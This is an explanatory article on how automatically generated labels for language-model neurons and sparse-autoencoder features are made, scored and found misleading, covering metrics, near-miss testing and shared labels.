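# How automatically generated labels for neurons and features mislead

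## How a label is made and what it claims

An automatically generated label is a short phrase that one language model writes to describe a component inside another. Recent examples on Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse such components, include "Time words", "numbers and counts" and "research/citations". A model can have hundreds of thousands of these components, too many for anyone to read through. A researcher who wants to know which parts of a model respond to medical text, for example, starts by searching the labels. Researchers hope to use the results to assess models' safety and edit their behaviour, so it matters how reliable the labels are.

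### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises the list until the model can predict the next token from it. Each layer contains a block of neurons. A neuron reads the current list for a token and outputs a single number, its activation. When that number is above zero, the neuron is active on the token, or fires. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model central to the early labelling work, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*).

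Neurons are awkward things to describe. According to the research that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) cite in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, most of them are polysemantic: they respond to two or more unrelated kinds of input. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round this. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first model's internal activations as a sum of a few active units out of many thousands. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two halves of it as

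f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's list of numbers for one token at one layer, and f is a much longer list, almost all zeros. The function σ does the zeroing: it sets every entry below a threshold to 0. The second line turns f back into x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

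The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second counts the non-zero entries of f, and λ sets how heavily each one weighs. (Other SAEs enforce sparsity by other means, for instance by keeping only the k largest entries.)

Each entry of f is one feature, and its value is the feature's activation on that token. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that under 1% of them are active on any one input. The widest SAEs in the Gemma Scope 2 release have about a million features.

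Nothing in that sum refers to meaning. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few active units, and researchers hope that these units will correspond to concepts people recognise. McDougall and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model is supposed to represent, a distinction that the more common word "feature" blurs.

### From corpus to label

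Researchers used to find out what each unit responds to by reading texts on which it fires and looking for what they had in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this. OpenAI released the resulting labels for all 307,200 neurons and warned that the vast majority scored poorly. Current pipelines for SAE features follow the same outline, and every step discards some information. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features with their pipeline would cost about $200.

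Labeling starts with running a corpus through the model. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from a public collection of training text, in stretches of 256 tokens. Kinds of text missing from the corpus cannot influence the label, and some features rarely or never fire on the text that is there. In one SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 30% per layer fired no more than 200 times, including 15% that never fired. The share that never fired fell to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with 256-token stretches from a corpus closer to the SAE's own training data. So a feature that never fires in one test may fire on longer stretches of text or text from a different source.

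As the model processes the text, the pipeline records each feature's activation on each token. This record links each feature to the input text but doesn't include the feature's effect on the model's output.

The next step is to choose activating examples. According to Lee and colleagues, Bills and colleagues used the five excerpts with the strongest activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues had found that strongly activating texts gave the explainer (the model that writes the label) more useful information than random ones. Paulo and colleagues instead show 40 excerpts from across the range of activation strengths. That is still a small sample. A feature active on one token in a thousand fires 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens, and the explainer receives a few dozen of those examples.

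The excerpts are also short. Paulo and colleagues cut theirs to 32 tokens, and they expect the method to miss features that depend on longer passages. One of Neuronpedia's methods shows 24 tokens around the peak activation. It also lists the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes, which restores a little of the information about the feature's effect on output that the recording step left out.

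The pipeline then marks the active tokens. Bills and colleagues listed every token beside its activation, which takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Paulo and colleagues print the whole excerpt with double angle brackets around the active tokens, then list the strengths of those activations. In a July 2024 post on an earlier version of this pipeline, the research group EleutherAI describes an optional cut-off that puts brackets only around tokens whose activation is above a set fraction of the excerpt's maximum. With the cut-off, the explainer cannot distinguish weaker activations from no activation.

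Losing the exact numbers seems to do little harm. Lee and colleagues compared the original format with four simpler ones. When GPT-4 wrote the labels, they found no significant difference overall in how well the labels predicted activations. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the simpler formats did better.

Last, the explainer gets its instructions. Paulo and colleagues ask it for a concise description and forbid lists of possible interpretations. They tell it that it need not mention uninformative examples, and they require the last line of its answer to be an interpretation. These instructions are sensible if the aim is a readable label, but they also tend to exclude minority patterns, doubts and rival readings, and they produce a label even when a feature has no pattern. The explainer also gets no excerpts in which the feature never activates, so it has little means of detecting that its description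 would fit many of those too.

The standard method is still to generate labels from activating examples, but a few labels are made without them. Neuronpedia has passed a feature's direction directly to a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to turn activations into text, and sometimes got reasonable descriptions.

### What a reader takes the label to claim

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as an illustration. Someone who meets it in a database and takes it at face value will believe roughly five things:

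1. The component fires on all inputs that fit the label.
2. It fires only on those.
3. The label names one thing.
4. All this holds on any text.
5. The label names what the component does in the model.

The people who build labelling pipelines do not promise all of this, but a label is only a few words long and has no qualifications, so it is natural to read it as if they did.

Huang and colleagues state the first two claims precisely. They treat the meaning of a label E as a set of strings, and the label is true of a neuron if, for every input q in a test set, the activation on q is above zero exactly when q is in that set. A label's wording can leave it unclear which strings are in the set. They assume, for example, that "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, and remark that such labels often need explanations of their own.

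The third claim is separate because a label of the form "A or B" can fully satisfy the first two while describing two unrelated things. On the fourth, OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels might do very badly on text unlike the corpus, since they only describe a correlation. The fifth claim goes beyond the input. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate label in either case. Huang and colleagues describe this as the distinction between information that a component encodes and information that the model uses.

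Precision and recall measure how far the first two claims hold. A label's precision is the fraction of matching inputs that activate the component. Its recall is the fraction of activating inputs that match the label. Claim 1 is true on the test set when precision is 1, and claim 2 is true on it when recall is 1.

Suppose that 1,000 texts fit a label. The feature fires on 600 of them, and on 1,200 texts in all. Then:

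- precision = 600 / 1,000 = 0.6
- recall = 600 / 1,200 = 0.5
- F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low unless both are high. In this example, 400 texts fit the label but don't activate the feature, and another 600 activate it but don't fit the label. The example is fair, since Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 for neuron labels that GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or higher.

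Plain accuracy would be useless for scoring labels. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical SAE feature below 0.01%, so a label that matched no contexts would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

### What the scores measure

Most pipelines test a label by giving it to a scorer, usually another language model, and measuring how well the scorer predicts the feature's activity from it. They do not compute precision and recall directly. Three kinds of score are widely used.

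Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, in which the scorer predicts the activation on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts with no tokens marked and judges which excerpts activate the feature. This tests whether the label picks out the right kind of text, but a scorer can do well without knowing which token activates the feature.

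In fuzzing, a judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are on the active tokens in some excerpts and on the wrong tokens in others.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on positive items and on negative items. Guessing gives 0.5. In one set of tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for randomly assigned labels.

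The same label can get very different scores from different methods. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label refers to verbs "that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scorer that sees "is" in brackets can recognize it as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in almost any passage.

A label can also score well and still have low precision on ordinary text. Suppose a label fits 90% of the excerpts on which a feature fires and 1% of those on which it does not. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its balanced accuracy is 0.945 and its precision is about 0.99. But if the feature fires on only 100 of a million ordinary excerpts, the label fits 90 of those and roughly 10,000 others, so its precision is below 0.01. EleutherAI pointed out in 2024 that counterexamples drawn at random are a weak test of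 precision.

Simulation has the same weakness when the sample is small. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 if the test includes both years equally often. But the 2023 scores used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the wrong label will nearly always get a perfect score.

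Label scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. For simulation on a small model, Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Average scores barely moved in most conditions, so a mean over hundreds of features may be fairly reliable, but the score for any single label is much less so. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

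Test items can also reveal the right answer without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating excerpts were 17-token windows cut around the peak activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that did the scoring reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880 if the marks on negative items are placed at random. There is little sign that the scorers used this shortcut. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely agreed with it, although there were only 16 such items per scorer. Chen proposes reporting each score next to the best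 result that a rule can get on the same items without using the label.

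## Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad when it fits many inputs that don't activate the neuron or feature, which gives it low precision. It is too narrow when it leaves out many inputs that do activate the neuron or feature, which gives it low recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the first problem with the label "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs, and the second with "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. A label can be too broad without being vague, since "animals" has a reasonably clear boundary even though it includes more than dogs.

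*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, taken from Bills and colleagues, of a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every activation but is too broad, because it also fits "bus stop" and "stop the car". Narrowing the label to "'stop' after 'don't'" excludes those phrases but also misses "can't stop".

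To illustrate the trade-off, suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus: 60 times after "don't", 40 after "can't", 50 after other negations such as "never", and 850 elsewhere. The feature fires on 100 of these 1,000 occurrences.

| Label | Occurrences that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
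| "stop" after a negation | 150 | 100 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A careful reader might well label the feature "'stop' after a negation", but a third of the occurrences that fit this label would not activate the feature. An exact label has to name both phrases that activate it. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use discourages this, because it tells the explainer to summarise patterns and not to focus on examples of important tokens. This advice suits a feature that fires on hundreds of different words, but it encourages too broad a label for a feature tied to two phrases.

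### Where the errors come from

Showing the explainer more examples does not solve the problem of overly broad labels, because it sees only activating examples. Forty excerpts ending in "don't stop" or "can't stop" all fit the label "the word 'stop'". A capable explainer will often choose the narrower label "'stop' after a negation", because forty negations in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence, but no excerpt rules out the broader one.

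Larger samples help more with labels that are too narrow than with labels that are too broad. If one activation in ten follows "can't", a sample of five random excerpts has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of those cases, while a sample of 40 has only a 1.5% chance. This assumes that the pipeline samples at random from all the activations, but many pipelines draw mostly from the strongest ones.

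Paulo and colleagues labelled two features twice, and the results show how the choice of excerpts can make a label broader or narrower. For the first feature, the explainer used the excerpts with the strongest activations to generate a label about a buffer as something that separates or protects. Given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it generated a wider label that also covered zones, cushions, "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The wider label scored higher, with 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one.

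For a feature about food, the result was the reverse. The strongest activations led to a label about eating, serving and storing food, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Excerpts from the whole range led to a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which fits almost any English sentence. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. So a wider sample of activations doesn't guarantee a label of the right breadth. If the weaker activations have little visible in common, the explainer may produce a label that fits nearly all text.

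Public databases also contain labels that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a label-writing model trained using feature activations, and compares two of its labels with Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, but the feature responds to the programming language Dart, including names such as "package:flutter". When a language model wrote texts to match Neuronpedia's label, none of them activated the feature. Neuronpedia labeled the other feature "third-person singular verbs", but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

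The paper treats the Dart label as an over-generalisation and the verb label as a hallucination. By precision and recall, they are the same error. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the verb label fits the activating texts, but it also fits a vast number of others. The two cases illustrate the new method, so they don't show how common such labels are.

### Why random negatives miss the error

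A test can show that a label is too broad only if it includes texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature. Most tests choose their non-activating texts at random, and few of those fit the label.

With the neuron that fires only on "2000" but carries the label "year 2000 and 2001", Huang and colleagues showed how easily five random texts miss the error. In general, if a share p of ordinary texts are near misses, the chance that n random texts include at least one of them is

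1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to np when np is small. Larger tests help less than one might hope. For p = 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5% with five texts and still only 9.5% with 100, the number of random negatives that Paulo and colleagues use in many of their experiments. It takes about 700 to reach an even chance and about 3,000 to reach 95%.

Finding one near miss is not enough either, because a single wrong answer among 100 negatives lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.005, which is less than the score varies from one random draw to the next.

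The same arithmetic applies to "stop". Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, so random non-activating texts are very diverse and unlikely to contain any particular word. Testing on such texts cannot show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. Simulation has a similar bias. According to EleutherAI, a simulator given the broad label could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation, because nearly every "stop" in the test set comes from an activating text.

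Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. A small SAE might have one feature for "stop" in general, while a larger one might have several for different uses of the word. The label "the word 'stop'" would be right for the small SAE's feature but too broad for each of the larger SAE's features. A test with randomly chosen negative examples would give the label a similar score in every case.

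### The 2023 audit of neuron labels

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the label. They took GPT-4's 2023 labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL and kept only those that had scored at least 0.8 in simulation, which should have been the most reliable. About 1,700 neurons qualified, the top 0.6%, and the team drew 300 of them at random.

The team tested each label on two sets of sentences. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one, then recorded whether the neuron fired on the phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each sequence fitted the label. Any activation above zero counted as firing. The team checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed wrong or ambiguous items. Most of the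 mistakes concerned spelling and other matters of form, which a program could check instead.

In this test, the labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried information.

The individual errors give a better sense of what went wrong:

- A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class. It did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but it did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.
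- A neuron labelled "color-related words" fired in a sentence with "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". It also fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.
- A neuron whose label begins with "the word 'most'" fired on that word in "for most people" and not in "the most talented artist".

The label about "most", like the one about "stop", identifies the right word but omits the context that matters. The labels about days and colours are both too broad and too narrow, since they include words that don't activate the neuron and leave out texts that do. Narrowing or widening such a label would fix only one of these errors.

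Both averages have limitations. The precision figure gives each of GPT-3.5's 20 phrases equal weight, so it measures how many kinds of matching phrase activate the neuron. Precision on running text could be higher or lower. The recall figure counts very weak activations as misses, although GPT-4 wrote the labels from the strongest ones. If only strong activations counted, the labels would score somewhat better than 0.50.

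The F1 of a label also had a correlation of −0.1 with its original score, so the original score did not help identify the best of the top labels. All 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range. The result therefore doesn't show whether a label scored at 0.9 is generally better than one scored at 0.2.

These results are for neurons labeled by a method that is now over three years old, so the figures do not apply to current labels for SAE features. The weakness the study found in the scoring persists because random negatives are still common. The study also intervened on the neurons to test whether they do what their labels suggest, which is a separate question.

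### Which scores notice a wrong boundary

Oikarinen and colleagues asked more generally which scores can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They begin with a toy example of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct label "pet", so recall alone cannot separate them. The label "dog" has a precision of 1, also the same as "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the label fits and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

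They then turned this into two tests for scoring metrics. Both start with a neuron and a record of which inputs fit its correct label. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by deleting about half of the inputs from that record at random. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by adding random inputs until the record is about twice as long. A usable metric should give the altered record a lower score in both tests. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. It must do this both on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly.

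Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics. For some of the common ones, the table shows the share of neurons in real models for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels (too narrow) | Extra labels (too broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
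| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |

AUC is the chance that a random activating input gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. Five metrics passed every test: F1, IoU, correlation on a uniform sample, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Two others had inconclusive results, and the rest failed.

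Balanced accuracy matters most here, because it is the usual way to report detection and fuzzing. A short calculation shows why it misses broad labels. Take a feature that fires on a share p of all texts, and a label that fits all of those texts plus an equal number of others. The extra texts make up p / (1 − p) of the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to

1 − p / (2(1 − p))

A label that fits all of a feature's activating texts and an equal number of others lowers balanced accuracy by 0.056 if the feature is active on 10% of texts. If the feature is active on 0.1%, the drop is only 0.0005, which is too small to count in the extra-labels test. A label that misses half of the activating texts lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25 at any frequency. For the rarer feature, balanced accuracy therefore penalises narrowness 500 times as heavily as breadth, although F1 falls to 0.67 in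 both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues also trace most of the failures to rarity. They found that every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test on concepts that cover more than 10% of inputs.

Even a better metric can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails when half of the sample is the strongest activations, as it was for the 2023 neuron scores. F1 would also be unreliable on a test set with equal numbers of activating and inactive texts, because a label's precision can look far higher there than it is in the corpus.

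The extra labels in the main test are random, whereas a real label that is too broad covers extra inputs of a particular kind. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extras with real superclasses of the concept, they got essentially the same results. In a separate experiment, they measured how consistently each metric ranks a neuron's correct label above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 on a uniform sample and 0.66 on a top-and-random one. But balanced accuracy, at 0.80, did almost as well as F1, at 0.81. Most of the incorrect labels in this experiment probably had little to do with the correct one, and balanced accuracy can detect that kind of mistake.

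The obvious solution is to test labels on text in its natural proportions, but this is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with an open model costs $588 for 100,000 features, at 100 texts per feature. If a feature fires on one text in 10,000, finding 100 activating texts takes about a million ordinary ones. At the same rate, having the scorer read them all would cost about $59 for that one feature.

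Gao and colleagues also judged that measuring the precision of English labels would take too much computation, so they used token patterns, which a program can match against any amount of text. Their method takes up to 16 texts that activate a feature and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace with a wildcard. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so that label was clearly too narrow. However, token patterns cannot express most of what an English label can, so the method provides little evidence about how broad English labels are.

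### Testing labels against near misses

Looking for near misses deliberately takes less work, and EleutherAI proposed a method for this in 2024. Every SAE feature has a direction, its column in the decoder matrix W_dec, and features with similar directions often respond to related things. To test a feature's label, one collects texts on which that feature does not fire but another with a similar direction does. If the scorer classifies these texts as fitting the label, the label is probably too broad. EleutherAI considered its results preliminary because the method did not properly account for features that tend to fire together.

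*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this idea to SAEs for eight language models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B. For 100 random active features in each SAE, one language model wrote a label and another used it to predict whether the feature would fire on a text. The activating texts stayed the same, while the negatives were either random texts or near misses. For standard SAEs, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across the eight models with random negatives, and from 0.64 to 0.71 with near misses. It fell for every model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the labels lost between 30% and 47% of their advantage over guessing. When the two language models swapped roles, the AUC again fell for every model, though by less.

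Part of that fall may be due to the scorer, which could have trouble judging near misses even with a perfect label. The experiment has no perfect labels for comparison. Still, the result suggests that scoring with random negatives makes labels look much more precise than they are.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that existing labels tend to be too broad and that they ignore polysemanticity. They test and improve labels using near misses, which are sentences chosen for their similarity to those that activate the feature but which do not activate it. A label that fits a near miss is wrong. They also divide each label into components, where other pipelines use a single phrase, and refine it over several rounds with a tree-based search.

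Close negatives give the explainer evidence it otherwise lacks. For example, a sentence containing "bus stop" that doesn't activate the feature rules out the label "the word 'stop'". Components let the explainer narrow a label without dropping part of what it covers. For the "stop" feature, one component could describe "don't stop" and another "can't stop". Ma and colleagues report that the component format and the tree search both improve label quality, and that testing with close negatives exposes biases in earlier methods.

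A language model can also write new texts from the label to test whether they activate the feature, as in *SAEExplainer*. This catches many broad labels. In EleutherAI's test of 300 labels for GPT-2 features, a significant fraction failed to produce texts that activated the feature. But a narrow label like "'stop' after 'don't'" would pass, since every text written from it would activate the feature and none would contain "can't stop". Oikarinen and colleagues find that tests of this kind favour labels that are too specific. The test can also miss a broad label if the model is given "the word 'stop'" and happens to write mostly sentences with "don't stop".

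Near misses are not a sample of ordinary text. A label that fits half of them might fit very few other inactive texts in a corpus, and someone searching for texts about Dart may not mind those errors. The near misses found also depend on which neighbours the SAE has. If no nearby feature fires on "bus stop", the method will not find that near miss. Some features skip cases that any short description would include, so even a label revised against every near miss would still have exceptions.

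## Vague labels and labels shared by many features

A vague label doesn't make clear which inputs fit it, so readers can't judge whether it is too broad or too narrow. Two readers given the label "animals" would sort most texts the same way. The label "function words in narrative text", a real example quoted by Parkhamchuk and Payne in *Automating interpretability with agents*, is harder to apply. Readers would have to decide whether a news report that tells a story counts as narrative, and whether every "the" in a novel should activate the feature.

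Labels that look exact can be vague. For example, "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, depending on the context. Huang and colleagues left out test sentences that fitted a label on one reading but not on another, so their precision and recall figures include no penalty for vagueness.

The penalty can be large. Suppose 400 texts clearly fit a label, another 600 fit it only on a loose reading, and the feature fires on 300 of the first group and none of the second. The label's precision is 0.75 on the strict reading and 0.30 on the loose one. When a language model scores the label, the score depends on which reading the model applies.

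Some phrases lengthen a label and make it vaguer. *Position* (2025), which compares features from different SAEs, lists a label about the token "int" "in various contexts". This could mean every occurrence of "int" or only some of them. The word "often" is similarly vague. Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a label about words for directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". The activating excerpts include "forced to retreat" and "circle back", but a reader can't tell from the label whether "walked into the shop" fits.

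A vague phrase in a label does no harm if it excludes nothing. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's tests, the label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, because almost every month name is in a temporal context. The label "function words in narrative text" scored 39% on detection and 68% on fuzzing.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, treat vagueness as worse than moderate breadth. To get good labels for training a label-writing model, they had a language model rate existing labels for specificity from 1 to 5. A useful but moderately broad label gets 3, and a "vague umbrella label" gets 2, which is too low to pass. Their examples of labels that should get at most 2 include "words with subsequent context" and "sentence endings". "Sentence endings" is very broad, but it is not vague in the sense used here, since a program could find most of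 them.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed 24 AI experts labels for GPT-2 features and asked them to write three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that would not. One label mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format". A participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", without which the feature does not activate. Every participant included "p.m." when the label instead used a structured notation to specify a time followed by that exact string. Participants did as well or better with the notation on nine of the 12 features.

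The notation can also be vague, as it does not specify whether the exact string "fruit" includes "Fruit". One feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift got the label "musician", which wrongly suggests that it would fire strongly on "guitarist".

### True labels that do not identify a feature

Even a clear label may not identify a single feature, because other features can have the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision, which is the reverse of polysemanticity. A feature's collision cluster is the set of all features with exactly the same label, and a collision occurs whenever that set has more than one member.

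McCann counted shared labels among 722 SAE features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these features by hand for a project called Sparse Feature Circuits. They used only 235 distinct labels, and 593 of the features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, and used 129 of the 235 labels only once.

McCann also measures how much a label helps to pick out a feature. Identifying one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the list. If n features have the same label, a reader who knows the label still lacks log₂ n bits. The average shortfall is

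H = Σ (n/N) log₂ n

where the sum runs over the distinct labels. For the 722 features:

- bits needed: log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50
- bits still missing after reading the label: H ≈ 2.85
- bits that the label supplies: 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65, or 70% of the total

The remaining uncertainty of 2.85 bits is equivalent to a choice among about seven features, since 2^2.85 ≈ 7.2. Some labels belong to only one feature, but 101 features share the label "plural nouns". That label alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 bits, about a third of the 2.85.

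### Testing a label against similar features

Detection, fuzzing and simulation each compare a label with the activations of a single feature, so the score doesn't depend on how many other features have the same label. McCann proves a formal version of this: if two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts, they get the same score.

The proof applies only to features that fire identically, and no description of their inputs could tell those apart. Two features that share a label but fire on different texts are more troublesome. The label cannot fit all and only the activating texts of both, so it must have imperfect precision or recall for at least one of them. McCann treats collision as independent of such errors and says that every label in a cluster may be fully accurate. That is true if "accurate" only means that the label fits the activating texts. By Huang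 and colleagues' stricter standard, many collisions probably involve labels that are too broad.

The annotators' notes support this reading. They describe various features labelled "plural nouns" as active in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had qualifications such as "mostly" or "except" in them.

McCann proposes discrimination scoring to expose shared labels:

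1. Find the k features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature under test. Overlap is the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each of these neighbours, sample pairs of texts. Only the tested feature fires on one text, and only the neighbour fires on the other.
3. Give a judge model the label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
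4. Score the label by the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the right text.

If one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour on plural nouns in biology, the label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer either text. The score should then be about 0.5, provided ties count as half. McCann's formula counts ties as failures, so a shared label could score close to 0 with a judge that only answers yes or no.

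With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge reads 64 texts per feature. McCann estimates that this is about 32 times the work of a detection score, but he seems to count a whole detection score as one reading, whereas Paulo and colleagues allow 100 readings. McCann has not yet run the method.

It resembles EleutherAI's near-miss test, except that EleutherAI chose neighbours by the similarity of their directions. Features with similar labels can point in very different directions, so a search by direction could easily miss such pairs. Meng and colleagues' model labelled one feature "lessons learned" and another in the same SAE "lessons", but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For "recent events and time" and "recent events", it was 0.18.

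Kim and colleagues had three experts compare similar features by reading their activating examples side by side. One expert found a feature for words beginning with "sta" that did not fire on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each label was accurate on its own. The experts placed between 18 and 57 of 16,384 features in pairs that divide a concept arbitrarily. This category is much narrower than features with similar labels, and by default the system did not show the experts pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.40.

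### From hand-written to machine-written labels

The 82.1% figure depends heavily on which features the annotators labelled. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, such as "promotes singular verbs", "plural subjects" and "she", and together they cover 326 of the 722 features. A project focused on grammar will collect many features for plurals. A random sample of the same size from a large SAE would cover more topics, and its features would probably share fewer labels. Labels could still be widely shared across the whole SAE, because each label has far more chances to recur among hundreds of thousands of features.

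The same label may also be right for features in different layers, since a model can represent the same property at many stages of processing. Of the 106 repeated labels, 60 appear in at least two layers, and McCann accepts that some of this redundancy may be harmless. But repetition across layers cannot explain all the shared labels. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 sites, each a particular component of a particular layer, which is an average of between five and six features per site. All ten features labelled "she" come from a single site.

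How much a shared label matters depends on what it's used for. Someone searching for everything related to plurals wants to find all 101 features. But someone who reads that a model relies on "a plural nouns feature" can't tell from the label which one it is, and switching off one may leave others that have a similar function.

McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared by several features even more often, because explainers are given fewer activations and the usual scores do not penalise generic labels, but has not measured this. Counting identical labels would not settle the question, because the wording often changes even when the same feature is labelled again. Boggust and colleagues labelled the same GPT-2 features five times each, using different samples of activating text. The wording never matched with a method adapted from Paulo and colleagues, and it matched 12.2% of the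 time with the 2023 OpenAI method and 33.6% with the structured notation. Two features with the same meaning are therefore also unlikely to get identical labels. In one case, two features from different layers both fired on the token "Advertisement", but one was labelled "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers".

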